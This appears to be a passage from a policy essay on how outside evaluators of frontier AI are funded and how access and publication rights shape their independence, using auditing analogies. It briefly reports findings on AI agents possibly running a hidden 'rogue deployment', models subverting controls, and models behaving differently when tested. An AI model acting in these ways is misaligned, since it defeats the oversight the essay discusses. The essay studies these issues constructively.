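Partners at Andersen, Enron's auditor, knew that Enron's accounting was risky. In February 2001 they discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100m a year, and kept it. The next month Andersen removed Carl Bass from the account after Enron complained about him. Bass was an in-house expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron went bankrupt that December.

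Penalties for bad audits had been modest until then. In June 2001 Andersen paid a $7m fine over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish collection company that had overstated its profits by more than $1bn. Andersen had billed the company's headquarters about $19m over seven years, more than half of it for work other than the audit. It also contributed to a settlement with shareholders.

Enron does not prove that consulting income corrupts auditors, because the audit fee alone was large enough to be tempting, and nobody knows what Andersen would have done without the $27m in consulting fees. The firm also had about $9bn in annual revenue to lose, far more than Enron could ever pay it. It lost that revenue after staff shredded Enron documents, prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice, and clients left in large numbers. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies in August 2002.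 The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

Such a large risk may not have deterred the firm because the people making the decisions bore only part of it. Enron was extremely important to the Houston partners who worked on its audit, while the risk to Andersen's name was spread across about 85,000 people worldwide. The inequality treats the auditor as a single decision-maker, but a large firm may not behave like one.

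Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor and created the audit regulator now funded by a levy on listed companies. Duflo and colleagues report that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to force companies to change audit firms regularly. Congress did not adopt the idea, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

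### Why fees may not buy opinions

The best-known evidence against a general problem with consulting fees is *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* by DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, also from 2002. They studied going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the next year. Companies want to avoid this warning because it can frighten lenders and suppliers. If consulting fees bought leniency, auditors who were paid more of them should give fewer warnings. The study found no significant link between warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees.

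They thought that the fear of lawsuits and a lost reputation probably outweighed what auditors could gain by pleasing a client. This is plausible for large accounting firms. In the invented example, an auditor with 21 other clients had enough to lose to deter it from pleasing a client, even with a 2% chance of detection, and the largest firms have thousands of clients. A company's failure is also hard to hide, and investors who lose money from it can sue an auditor who gave no warning.

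Reputation can also encourage leniency, as it does among garages. Its effect probably depends on what the client needs from the report. A company that sells shares needs investors to believe its accounts, so an auditor known to be lenient is less useful to it. A driver only needs the certificate, whether or not anyone believes it.

Going-concern opinions may also be a poor place to look for bias, because an auditor has little future income to protect if the client is about to go bankrupt. Suppose the company in the invented example may well fail, so the chance of keeping it as a client after a good report is only 60%. The cost of honesty then drops from about $559,000 to about $39,000. Consulting fees could have more influence on how auditors treat healthy companies that exaggerate their profits, which was Enron's situation for years.

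Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found a link even for these opinions. In Australian audits, auditors gave fewer going-concern warnings to distressed clients that paid them more for other services. But this may not reflect bias. The accounting profession has long argued that auditors learn about a client from their other work, and a better-informed auditor might raise fewer false alarms.

The evidence on consulting fees is therefore mixed, and much weaker than the evidence on companies choosing their own auditor. Even if these fees do no harm on average, they could still matter, because a single bad audit can cost investors billions.

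### How well this transfers to AI

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the one in Gujarat on AI evaluators, or to have shown that any of them softened a report to keep a client. The reason for concern is that they face similar incentives to auditors in the other markets, though AI differs from those markets in ways that could make the problem either better or worse.

Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so an evaluator that charges them will have few clients and will lose much of its income if one leaves. In the invented example, an evaluator with four equal clients and a 2% chance of detection would expect to lose about $83,000 by lying and $559,000 by being honest. Its reputation would not protect it as a large accounting firm's might. Most developers can also respond to a bad report by going without an evaluator, whereas a listed company must have an auditor and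 a driver must have a certificate.

There are also few good evaluators, so a developer has less opportunity to shop around. Chile's inspection stations suggest that this protection would be fragile, since one new competitor was enough to change how an existing station behaved. More evaluators would be useful, partly because too few people can do the work, but competition for the same few developers could make their reports less honest.

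It is uncertain how much a developer values credibility. If it wants governments and business customers to believe that its model is safe, it has a reason to hire an evaluator known for being strict. If it mainly needs to say that an outside assessment took place, its position is closer to the driver's. Many AI evaluators chose the work because they worry about the technology, and they may care more about a false report than the inequality accounts for. That offers some protection, though not much against the unconscious bias that Bazerman described.

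Bias is harder to detect in AI evaluation because there is no agreed standard. Gujarat's auditors had to report a number against a fixed limit, so their false readings clustered just below it. An AI evaluator can please a developer without writing anything false, by choosing easier tests, spending less time trying to break the safeguards or describing a worrying result in mild language. In New York, leniency grew most where the test was easiest to manipulate, and most AI evaluations leave the tester far more discretion than a tailpipe test does.

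On the other hand, a developer has less reason to punish an evaluator for an unfavorable report if no rule attaches a consequence to it. The evaluator would then be less tempted to soften its findings, but accuracy would also matter less, because a report that nobody acts on might change nothing. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because an accurate report could lead the regulator to close them.

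AI evaluators also face weaker liability than accountants. Investors have long sued accountants, but there is no comparable record of people suing an AI evaluator over a report that missed a danger. Outside researchers can sometimes expose a false report about a public model's safeguards by breaking those safeguards soon after release, but they cannot do this for a model that the developer uses only internally.

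Back-checks would often be harder in AI. The colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, while two AI evaluators can get different results from the same model because they gave it different instructions or tools. The developer may also have changed the model between tests. But if the developer saves a copy of the model and the evaluator keeps its code and settings, a second team could repeat a capability test more exactly than anyone can repeat a measurement of smoke from a chimney.

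Having a second team repeat the audit would not work if the audit relies on interviews or on judging whether managers took a warning seriously. People may answer differently the second time, especially if they have seen the first report. The second team would also need the developer's permission to come in and would have to be independent of the first. Gujarat could use engineering colleges that never competed for the same plants, but in AI the people qualified to check an evaluator's work are often its competitors or former colleagues.

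## How private AI evaluators earn their income

Outside evaluators do a fairly small part of the testing of frontier AI. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 "system cards", the reports that developers publish with new models, and found that developers had done 68% of them in-house. The rest average about two per system card. Outside evaluators have to pay staff whom AI companies would also like to hire, and they get the money from donors, from the companies they assess, or from investors and product sales.

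| Income | Examples | What it pays for | What could end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donations | METR | Research and assessments that the evaluator chooses | Donors change their priorities or lose their own money |
| Fees from AI companies | Accenture's work at Anthropic, Apollo Research's evaluation contracts | An assessment of one developer | The developer does not renew the contract |
| Investors and product sales | Vals AI, Apollo Research | Staff and products, often before there is enough revenue | Investors refuse another round, or customers stop buying |

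### Donations

METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a programme housed at TED, the conference organiser. METR also names the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its donors. CNBC found $13.6m of contributions in METR's tax filing for 2024. In August 2026, METR announced that donors had committed about $71m over the previous six months. They may pay this over several years, so comparing it with the 2024 figure does not reveal how fast METR's annual income has grown.

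How long the $71m lasts depends heavily on what AI companies pay their staff, because METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. At the $350,000 per employee that the Institute for Progress assumed for the American testing centre, 50 people would cost $17.5m a year, and the money would last about four years. At $1m each, it would last about 17 months. Given METR's promise on salaries, the real cost could be well above $350,000 per employee.

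Donations let an evaluator choose its own questions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. None of the four companies had much reason to pay for a study of its competitors' private models, and the competitors might have refused access to an evaluator paid by a rival.

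Donors can bias an evaluator too. Many of METR's supporters presumably worry about catastrophes from AI, and a reassuring report might lead them to give less. METR's study contained good news as well as bad, which is some evidence that it does not simply tell donors what they expect to hear. Still, donors can influence an evaluator without changing its findings, by paying for research on one danger and not another.

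METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments. According to CNBC, it said publicly that OpenAI had not paid for METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. METR also bans donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it said it was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR set the stricter rule itself and could relax it. The rule probably costs METR money, because many employees of AI companies are wealthy and some of them worry about the technology.

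Even the stricter rule does not exclude all money connected to AI companies. Jane Street has invested in Anthropic, so donors who work there may have an indirect interest in how well Anthropic does. METR also lists donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Tallinn has also called for a pause in the development of more powerful AI, so his investments alone do not show what he wants from METR. Nobody has shown that a donor asked METR to treat a company leniently.

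The free tokens that METR gets from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are a more direct form of dependence. METR could buy tokens for public models, but it cannot buy access to models that a company has not released. If a company stopped providing tokens, it would mainly obstruct tests of its own models, whereas losing a donor would affect all of METR's work.

METR earns income from the British institute and from advising the EU's AI Office on loss-of-control risks. This makes it a little less dependent on philanthropy, but a change in public policy could end either source. METR's conflict-of-interest policy applies equally to all of these relationships and commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose any that remain in the reports they might affect.

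### Fees from AI companies

Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly "given the importance and urgency of this work", CNBC reports. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces Anthropic's long-term preference for pooled or government funding to a policy framework from June 2026. Neither kind of fund existed in September, so waiting for one would have delayed the work. But Anthropic's reason for paying directly does not make the arrangement more independent, and a temporary arrangement can last for years if nobody has a strong reason to replace it.

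Until a better system exists, Anthropic plans to fund different evaluators in different ways, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. It has been discussing trials with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money. Anthropic could therefore have an evaluator it pays, Accenture, and a donor-funded one, such as METR, working inside the company at the same time. If both published reports on the same model, readers could compare them, but one pair of reports would show little about the effect of funding because Accenture and METR differ in many other ways.

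Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Spread evenly, $1bn is $200m a year, more than twice the British institute's annual budget. Accenture describes the same investment more broadly, as money for "AI safety". Neither company has said how much of Anthropic's $1bn will go to Accenture as fees.

Accenture could easily survive without this $200m, which is about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70bn. Losing the contract would probably be much more serious for Faculty, the part of Accenture that will lead the evaluations. Arthur Andersen's Houston partners were in a similar position with Enron.

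Apollo Research argues that evaluators should charge, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that it generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price, at least until the field has developed better mechanisms. A reasonable case for charging is that developers create the need for evaluations and can afford them. An evaluator with paying clients can also hire more people when demand grows, without first having to persuade a foundation to fund them.

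Apollo's norms address some of the risks. It refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and it does not accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Without the rule on grants, a developer could pay a flat fee and then reward a gentle report with a donation. But a developer can still take its next contract elsewhere after a harsh report, and the risk of losing customers this way was the main source of leniency among car inspectors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor in this position has to ask whether its business is going to "dry up".

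OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether it pays the four groups it named as embedded assessors in November 2026. In October it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, but those contracts may cover only access and confidentiality. METR refuses compensation for risk assessments, which suggests that it receives no fee, while Apollo's norms make a fee likely. It is harder to guess whether Transluce and Goodfire are paid. Without that information, a reader who finds one assessor's reports gentler than another's cannot tell whether payment might be part of the reason.

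Goodfire also has an unusual conflict of interest. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, so OpenAI's main competitor may partly own one of OpenAI's assessors. Anthropic could benefit if Goodfire were too harsh on OpenAI, while a fee from OpenAI would give Goodfire a reason to be lenient. These pressures would not necessarily cancel out, and readers of its assessments would have trouble telling which had more effect.

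### Investors and product sales

Vals AI builds tests of how well AI models perform tasks in particular industries. It announced a $40m funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year, according to CNBC. Investors can finance such growth before an evaluator has many customers, and they do not have to share a foundation's views about which AI risks matter. But they expect a return, so the company eventually has to sell much more or find a buyer. AI developers are obvious candidates for either role, customer or buyer.

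The sale of an evaluator can create a conflict of interest even if its work stays the same. Faculty was already testing models for leading AI companies when Accenture bought it, and it now belongs to a group that makes money by helping businesses install those companies' products. An evaluator's promises about independence are therefore less useful if they do not bind a future owner.

Apollo Research has an arm for selling tools that monitor AI agents. The conflicts of interest this creates depend on who buys the tools. If the developers Apollo evaluates buy them, Apollo has more to lose from offending those developers. Suppose an evaluator earns $1m a year from assessing a company and another $4m, at the same profit margin, from selling it software. If the company would cancel both contracts after a bad report, the evaluator has five times as much at stake as it would with the assessment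 contract alone.

If Apollo sells monitoring software to ordinary businesses that use AI agents, it could benefit from making the agents look dangerous, because worried businesses buy more monitoring. This is a reason to check its alarming findings as carefully as its reassuring ones. Apollo would also have a conflict of interest if it had to judge a developer's safeguards that included its own software. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar point about firms that help design the controls they later review.

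Keeping the product business in a separate arm should help, especially if the evaluators' pay does not depend on sales. The norms Apollo published before it set up that arm do not mention product sales. Extending the ban on grants and investments to sales to evaluated developers would be simple, but Apollo could lose some of its most natural customers.

Accenture has the largest known conflict of this kind. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), it is already the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies also announced a joint business group in December 2025, which gives Accenture an interest in Claude's reputation. A report of serious faults in Claude could make Accenture's clients hesitate to install it, even if Anthropic took the criticism well.

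Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had signed a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, because it could sell OpenAI's models if its relationship with Anthropic soured. Accenture's agreement with Anthropic also allows it to assess OpenAI, but it would then have the same conflict of interest.

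The commercial work has some benefits for the evaluation. Anthropic says Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform its approach to safety, and a firm with about 9,000 clients would damage its reputation if it hid a danger that later harmed them. The evidence on whether consulting income makes accountants lenient is mixed, so Accenture's other business does not prove that its reports will be lenient. But the companies' press releases announcing the deal do not mention the conflict of interest. When NPR asked about it, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture referred to the releases.

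### Shared donors, shares and staff

Evaluators that take no money from AI companies can still depend on the same few funders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that money for outside evaluations comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources that recur across evaluators, and that this concentration is greater than chance would produce. Some of the money comes from developers whose models the evaluators help to test. The study counted only the funding links that evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be more.

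If several evaluators share a donor, one funding decision could close them all. Suppose five evaluators each rely on a different donor, and each donor has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If the donors decide independently, the chance that all five evaluators lose their main funding in the same year is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five rely on one such donor, the chance is 10%. Sharing a donor doesn't change the average number of evaluators that lose their main funding each year, but it makes all five much more likely to lose it at once.

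Shared donors also make agreement between evaluators less informative. If two groups reach the same conclusion about a model, a sceptic can point out that the same foundation pays both. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports a broader objection, in which critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and whose donors have long funded AI safety research. These ties may affect which risks an evaluator studies, but they are a poor reason to dismiss a test result that other people can reproduce.

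Staff who still own shares in a former employer could lose money by criticising it. If a critical report lowered the share price by 5%, someone with $2m of shares would lose $100,000. Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of its evaluation. METR's policy is more flexible and balances "required skills and potential bias", according to NPR. A strict rule is easier for outsiders to trust, but in a small team it may exclude the person who knows the most about the model. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have met the companies' staff during their careers.

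Evaluators can still have personal ties to AI companies after selling their shares. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close relationships with AI company employees. Friends inside a company can help an evaluator understand what is happening there, but they also make it less pleasant to publish something that could hurt them.

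AI companies also affect evaluators' budgets by competing for the same researchers. METR said in its fundraising appeal that it had to compete with AI companies for staff while pay was "skyrocketing", and that the amount it could raise partly limited its hiring. METR can match a company's base salary if its donors give enough, but as a non-profit it has no shares to offer. A developer can therefore weaken an evaluator by hiring its best people, even if it doesn't mean to.

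### What evaluators disclose

Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard of "minimum operating conditions" for evaluations. An evaluator that follows it answers a list of questions about the conditions it worked under and its conflicts of interest. METR helped develop the standard.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release, and that it received four. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio also disclosed that it had reduced the scope of its assessment. Readers could therefore see that any reassuring result came from a short, limited test.

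Information about an evaluator's funding can help readers judge its findings. METR wrote in one report that its work with unreleased models and the free computing it receives give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". This disclosure is unusually frank, and it gives readers reason to check whether METR's findings are too polite. No law requires evaluators to adopt the AEF-1 standard, so one with more embarrassing relationships could avoid disclosing them by declining to adopt it.

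Disclosure also corrects less bias than people may expect. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Professional evaluators with reputations to protect may behave better than advisers in a short experiment, but the result is a reason to avoid a serious conflict when possible rather than only disclose it.

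### The White House accord

Demand for outside evaluators may soon grow faster than donations can, partly because of a voluntary White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, according to the National Law Review, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the reports. The accord sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance.

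At a later meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to a White House statement quoted by Reuters. They also agreed to form the internal team and announce a process for putting controls in place by that date. They committed to setting minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards it is supposed to check are due.

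The accord does not say how to choose the auditor, who should pay or what counts as independence. The word "hire" suggests that the companies will choose and pay the auditors themselves. METR refuses payment for risk assessments, so a company could not hire it in the ordinary sense, though the company might count METR's unpaid work towards the commitment. The accord also does not define what an auditor has to do, so Anthropic's agreement with Accenture and OpenAI's with its four assessors may already meet the commitment. It does not require anyone to publish the audit reports.

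Desai warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would benefit from strict standards, but the accord does not address assessors' qualifications or conflicts of interest, which supports her warning. She would like minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and independent checks on the quality of their work.

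Big consulting and accounting firms are probably best placed to meet the December deadline, because they have staff to spare and already sell this kind of service. Many of them also do other business with AI companies. Specialist evaluators know more about testing models, but there are only a few dozen of them in the world, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI companies. He expects an "influx of capital" into the field. More fee income would let evaluators hire more people, but it could also persuade donors that AI companies should now pay for evaluation. That would make it harder for METR to keep refusing AI companies' money.

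## Dependence on companies for access and permission to publish

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's cooperation. Before METR can assess an unreleased model, the company has to provide access to the model, share training and incident records, and make staff available to answer questions. The company usually also has a say in which private details METR can publish. A company that disliked one report could refuse to take part in the next.

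METR needed the consent of four companies to study their most capable internal models and to disclose non-public information in its report. Each company gave METR access to its models, including the text they write while working through a problem, and private information about how it monitors them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR then wrote each company a private report, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. A company could therefore have withheld a fact that readers needed to judge METR's conclusions.

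Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice, so a developer required to admit an evaluator could still offer very little access.

Dependence on access creates a weaker form of the incentive to please a paying client. METR would lose no fee if a company denied it access, but it would lose the chance to write reports that hardly anyone else can write and that its donors presumably value.

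So far METR has been willing to criticise a company it depends on. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems doing AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR thought a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed it. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. This is good evidence that an unfavourable review does not always lead a company to cut off an evaluator's access, but METR had criticised an argument in a report, not exposed something that Anthropic wanted to hide. Anthropic had also just publicly promised to bring in outside evaluators, and few organisations were qualified.

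### Why evaluators want to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before releasing it to the public. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

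Apollo would benefit from more demand for the evaluations it sells, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its argument. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. The evaluator should learn much more this way than by testing only the final model, but needs the company's continuing permission.

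### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Amodei said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 5 October, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that the description of strict control did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications.

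Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This could matter as much as the computer access, because an evaluator may not know to ask for a document until somebody mentions it.

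Anthropic keeps three kinds of information from the team: customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models (the design of the underlying networks). Withholding the first two is easy to defend. Anthropic withholds architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it, though Clubic reports that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Architecture can matter for safety. For example, a model designed to do more of its reasoning without writing it down would be harder to monitor.

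METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has no veto and can only require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as examples. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

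The right to object gives Anthropic a reason not to abuse redactions, because an evaluator's complaint would probably attract more attention than the deleted sentence would have. But outsiders still could not read the sentence to judge who was right.

In return, the six evaluators have signed binding agreements and work separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the team's colleagues from checking its evidence before publication.

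Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers, so on a strict reading it is not fully operationally independent. The same would be true of any embedded evaluator, which suggests that deep access and complete operational independence are incompatible.

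Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after this review. A trial period is reasonable before a company shares secrets with a new organisation, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to be polite in its first reports, because the company will use them to decide whether to move it to a higher tier.

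### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements give outside assessors deep access to particular parts of the company. In its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promises "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each assessor's access depends on its assignment.

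Apollo Research has published the most detail about its terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI has set out four claims for Apollo to assess:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
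- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about it, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. It can also redact confidential information from the reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions.

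Conversations with employees have stricter rules. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If someone not on OpenAI's list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio.

Apollo also cannot publish information based on what employees say unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks during training. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo cannot find independent evidence, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

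The rule has some advantages. Employees can be wrong about things outside their own work, and OpenAI would find it harder to back away from a formal statement than from a remark in a meeting. But a request for attestation could reveal that someone has talked. If only a few approved employees knew about the monitor, OpenAI might easily guess who had talked. An engineer who understood this might not mention the monitor.

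METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward the behaviour they want. METR can examine saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and alerts about possible misbehaviour. OpenAI limited the assignment to this run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The largest run is a sensible choice, and it is hard to argue that OpenAI picked an easy case. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.

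Transluce's review covers the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main training stage. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training, and Mowshowitz thinks this work looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that a developer might want to buy has an extra reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

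### How this compares with Altman's promise

Altman promised assessors "employee-like access" on 12 September, but the November agreements give them much less freedom than most employees have. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Employees can also normally talk to colleagues without needing the company's approval for each one.

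OpenAI expects to extend the agreements, and told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the programme to the less demanding White House accord and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's pledge.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the scope | METR chooses its methods and criteria within the access Anthropic allows | OpenAI and Apollo agree on claims, models and periods | OpenAI and METR agree on one training run, and METR sets priorities within it |
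| Who can end the work | No law stops Anthropic from withdrawing access | Due to last four months, and OpenAI would have to agree to an extension | The first phase covers one run, and OpenAI would have to agree to more |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and usually model architecture | Information outside the agreed scope, or for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | Information outside the agreed access, and confidential details in reports |
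| Can the evaluator disclose this? | Yes, and it can publicly dispute redactions | Yes, and it can explain how they affect its conclusions | Yes for major redactions, according to OpenAI |

Both companies let evaluators say that something is missing. The biggest difference is how easily an evaluator can follow an unexpected lead. If METR's team at Anthropic hears about a worrying incident in another project, it can probably investigate. Apollo may first have to persuade OpenAI that the incident falls within one of the four claims.

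A narrow scope can also be useful. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a frontier AI company. He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. A team of six may reach firmer conclusions by investigating four claims for four months than by trying to follow everything. Critics would worry less about the narrow scope if the evaluator chose the claims itself.

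OpenAI's earlier arrangements gave outside teams more freedom to decide what to look for but let them see much less of the company. In November 2025, OpenAI described its outside assessments as "open-ended testing" in which teams applied their own methods.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, presumably METR and Redwood Research, which documented the incident together. The three later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio.

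Korbak's role does not show that OpenAI dismissed him because of his contact with evaluators. The station's report gives no reason for the dismissals, and a company can have legitimate grounds for dismissing someone who works with outsiders. Korbak has since called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly. He may hold a grudge against OpenAI, but the published terms support his narrower point that the assessors do not have the same access as employees.

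The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder, whatever the reason for them. An employee deciding whether to tell Apollo about a problem may remember what happened to Korbak and say nothing. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed a partial remedy, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff. Such interviews would help less under Apollo's terms, because Apollo would still need OpenAI's attestation to publish information it could not otherwise establish.

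### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to restrict what evaluators see and publish. Disclosure could help attackers or reveal a new training method that could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. Reuters' sources said the companies feared embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals.

The companies discussed two ways to prevent this. One was to have their own employees observe the evaluators at work, which would make it difficult for staff to speak frankly. The other was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. With so few qualified evaluators, this could leave some companies without a good one. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company seems to have insisted on a ban covering the whole organisation. Keeping METR's Anthropic team separate from its colleagues addresses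 much of the same risk with fewer drawbacks.

Some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. For example, competitors would like to know how much computing power a company used to train a model, but an evaluator might need that figure to judge how quickly the company's models are improving. If the company redacts the figure, readers have to trust the evaluator's conclusion without being able to check it.

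Anthropic's February risk report also relied partly on unpublished evidence. METR had seen some of it through other work with Anthropic but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Readers therefore knew that private evidence existed but had no independent opinion on whether it needed to be secret. An evaluator could routinely give such an opinion, as METR's new agreement allows it to do for redactions. A second evaluator with its own access could also check conclusions that the first cannot fully support in public.

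Contracts can restrict evaluators more than companies' public promises suggest. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the evaluator learns inside the company, the company can effectively veto publication.

### Bank examiners

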